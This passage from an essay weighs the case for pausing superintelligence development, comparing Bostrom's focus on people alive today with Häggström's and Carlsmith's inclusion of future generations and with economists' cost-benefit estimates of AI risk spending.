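The simple test also assumes that a year's pause postpones the benefits by a year. In practice, new medicines need trials and factories, so most people dying this year would die whatever AI companies did. A pause would still lead to loss of life, but the loss would come later and be less certain. If a cure takes ten years to reach patients after superintelligence arrives, a one-year pause means the cure comes too late for people who die in the eleventh year.

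A one-year pause would do less harm if it postponed cures by less than a year. It might, because doctors and chemists could keep finding new uses for existing AI. If trials were the main cause of delay, companies could also run trials of the drugs they already had. If the pause postponed cures by only six months, the break-even risk reduction would fall from 0.6 points to 0.3.

Weaker AI might also help people survive the wait. Bostrom considers a case where medicine lowers everyone's death rate to that of a 20-year-old before superintelligence is launched. In the scenario with the early burst of research, the best pause for a system with a 50 percent risk would then lengthen from 1.3 years to 6.3, or to 14.9 with a lower discount rate. But he thinks the death rate is more likely to rise at first, because weaker AI could spread the ability to make biological weapons faster than it could get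 new drugs through trials.

The size of the benefit matters even more than its timing. Suppose AI will never end ageing but will add 20 years to the life of everyone who is alive when it arrives, and that it has a 20 percent chance of killing everyone. In a year of waiting, 0.75 percent of people die and miss the extra 20 years. Since they had only an 80 percent chance of getting those years, the average loss is 0.12 life years per person. But waiting also gives everyone else one more year of life if the launch does kill them, and a 20 percent chance of that is worth about 0.2 life years per person. Waiting a year is then worthwhile even if it doesn't reduce the risk. The case for hurrying therefore depends on radical life extension, and someone who expects AI to be only as useful as the best medicine so far has little reason to accept a large risk now.

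### The future and the people in it

In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects to Bostrom's whole approach. Bostrom's paper leaves out future generations, even though his earlier work made him one of the best-known advocates of protecting them. It also assumes that people want above all to live long and well, when many care about their children's lives or humanity's survival. Häggström thinks an ordinary person would find it absurd to accept even a 1 percent chance of dying in an AI disaster in return for living to 1,000.

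Häggström also complains that Bostrom never mentions consent, and would want at least a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone built superintelligence. That seems reasonable, since building it would put everyone at risk. But nobody has asked people with fatal illnesses whether they consent to a pause, either, and a majority vote could leave them without a treatment they would have accepted a large risk to get.

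One commenter similarly objected that, by the paper's reasoning, any earlier generation should have gambled everything on a slim hope of immortality. If success means 1,400 years of life and refusal means 40, the calculation favours any gamble with at least a 3 percent chance of success. Another commenter predicted that people would cite the paper to support speeding up AI and forget its narrow assumptions.

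Bostrom replied to the first commenters that he "would not argue that this is the correct stance". He regards it as one part of a more complicated ethics, a "moral parliament" in which several views carry weight, and thinks it is useful to work out what each one implies. He conceded that people might quote the paper carelessly. One commenter defended the focus on the living by pointing out that birth rates are falling and governments do little for the distant future. That fairly describes how people behave, but most parents would be horrified by a plan that let them live for centuries at a high risk that their children would never grow up.

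Bostrom (2003) reached almost the opposite conclusion by counting everyone who might ever live. He estimated that our part of the universe could support so many people that each second of delay in settling it loses more than ten trillion potential lives. But extinction would lose the whole future, while delay would lose only a small share of it, because galaxies last for billions of years. If a settled future lasted a billion years, a delay of ten million years would lose 1 percent of it, the same as a 1-percentage-point rise in the chance of extinction. On this view, almost any gain in safety is worth almost any realistic delay.

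The two papers are more consistent than they look. The 2003 paper noted that someone who cares only about existing people should give speed much more weight, because those people must live long enough to benefit. The 2026 paper analyzes that case in detail.

Most people probably care about both their own survival and humanity's. Let $a$ be the share of the weight they put on existing people living to see the benefits, with the rest on humanity surviving at all. Let $b$ be the chance per year that something other than AI destroys humanity, and assume that superintelligence would end that danger. To a close approximation, waiting a year is worth it if

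$$p - q > (am + b)(1-q)$$

Carlsmith uses 0.75 percent a year for $m$ and 0.1 percent for $b$, and concludes that a delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk from AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point a year. With $q$ at 20 percent, the formula gives a threshold of 0.68 points for someone who cares only about the living, 0.08 for someone who cares only about humanity's survival, and 0.38 for someone who gives both equal weight.

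Even the last person shouldn't wait for millions of years, because other dangers would add up. Suppose again that the risk from AI starts at 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year. Humanity then has the best chance of surviving if it waits 29 years, when the risk from AI is slightly under 1 percent. This assumes researchers keep up the same rate of progress throughout. If progress slowed earlier, the best wait would probably be shorter.

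Carlsmith thinks safety research could easily meet these standards for some years, though maybe not for decades. He calls ignoring future people "a morally glaring omission". If the world could start and stop a pause rationally, Carlsmith would expect the pause to last several years. Other dangers, especially engineered diseases, might grow during a pause, which would be a reason to hurry. But the years after superintelligence arrives might be dangerous too, in which case hurrying would save less than the formula assumes. Carlsmith also warns that the real world is very far from the one in these calculations, and considers the practical difficulties of a pause more important.

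### What economists would pay

A government that cared only about its living citizens could still justify a large effort to prevent a catastrophe. Shulman and Thornley argue that the case based on future generations would require extreme sacrifices from people today, which no democracy would accept. They show that ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies spending much more to reduce catastrophic risks than governments do now.

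*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) applies the usual value of $10 million a life to AI risk. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than America's yearly output of about $85,000 per head. During the COVID pandemic, Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP in response to a disease that killed about 0.3 percent of those at risk. Many experts think AI is at least that dangerous. In a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers that Jones cites, the median estimate of the existential risk was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question.

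How much a country should spend also depends on how much safety the money buys. Jones's main example assumes a 1 percent risk that arrives after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. The best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year, which lowers the risk to 0.67 percent. Jones also ran the model ten million times with different assumptions. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the runs, mostly because the risk was tiny or money did little to reduce it. The same problem applies to a pause, since nobody knows how much a dollar or a month of delay would reduce the risk.

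Jones assumes in this paper that AI is coming and asks how much to spend on making it safer. An earlier paper, *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how much risk people should accept in return for faster growth. SIEPR, a Stanford research institute, describes an example in which AI makes people 50 times richer over 40 years but has a 1 percent chance each year of killing everyone, which adds up to about a one in three chance over the whole period.

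Whether people should accept that depends on how much they value extra wealth. If each doubling of income is equally valuable however rich you are, which economists call log utility, a one-in-three chance of extinction can be worth it. But most people's satisfaction probably levels off. Under a common alternative, becoming 50 times richer gives you 98 percent of all the satisfaction that money could add, so there is little reason to risk your life for more. The highest acceptable risk can then fall to 2 percent or less. It rises to about 25 percent if AI also halves the death rate, according to Jones's slides, because extra years of life don't lose their value as quickly as extra money.

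We can also use Jones's example to test a one-year delay. Suppose that AI would raise growth from 2 to 10 percent a year without lengthening anyone's life, that the average person has 40 years left, and that the risk after the delay is 20 percent. Jones's value of life implies that a year of life is worth about 4.5 years of income. Under log utility, the delay has to cut the risk by about 0.6 percentage points to be worth it, as in the simple test. If satisfaction levels off as income rises, the delay is worth it even if the risk doesn't fall, because an extra year of life before taking the risk is worth more than getting rich a year sooner.

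Houlden's *The AI Dilemma* extends Jones's model to include economic growth from sources other than AI and the option to pause deployment and work on safety. Growth from other sources weakens the case for accepting a high risk, since people who refuse that risk still get richer.

The gains in these models are far larger than anything AI has delivered so far. Suppose, for comparison, that AI has raised American GDP by 0.6 percent. That would be worth about $500 a year to the average American. If we value a life at $10 million, it would be as valuable as lowering each person's chance of death by 0.005 percentage points.

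GDP misses much of what people get from free or cheap AI services, so the true benefit would be larger. But a pause on new models would leave those services running. It would mainly give up benefits that haven't arrived yet, so the case against pausing rests mostly on forecasts, as does the case for it.
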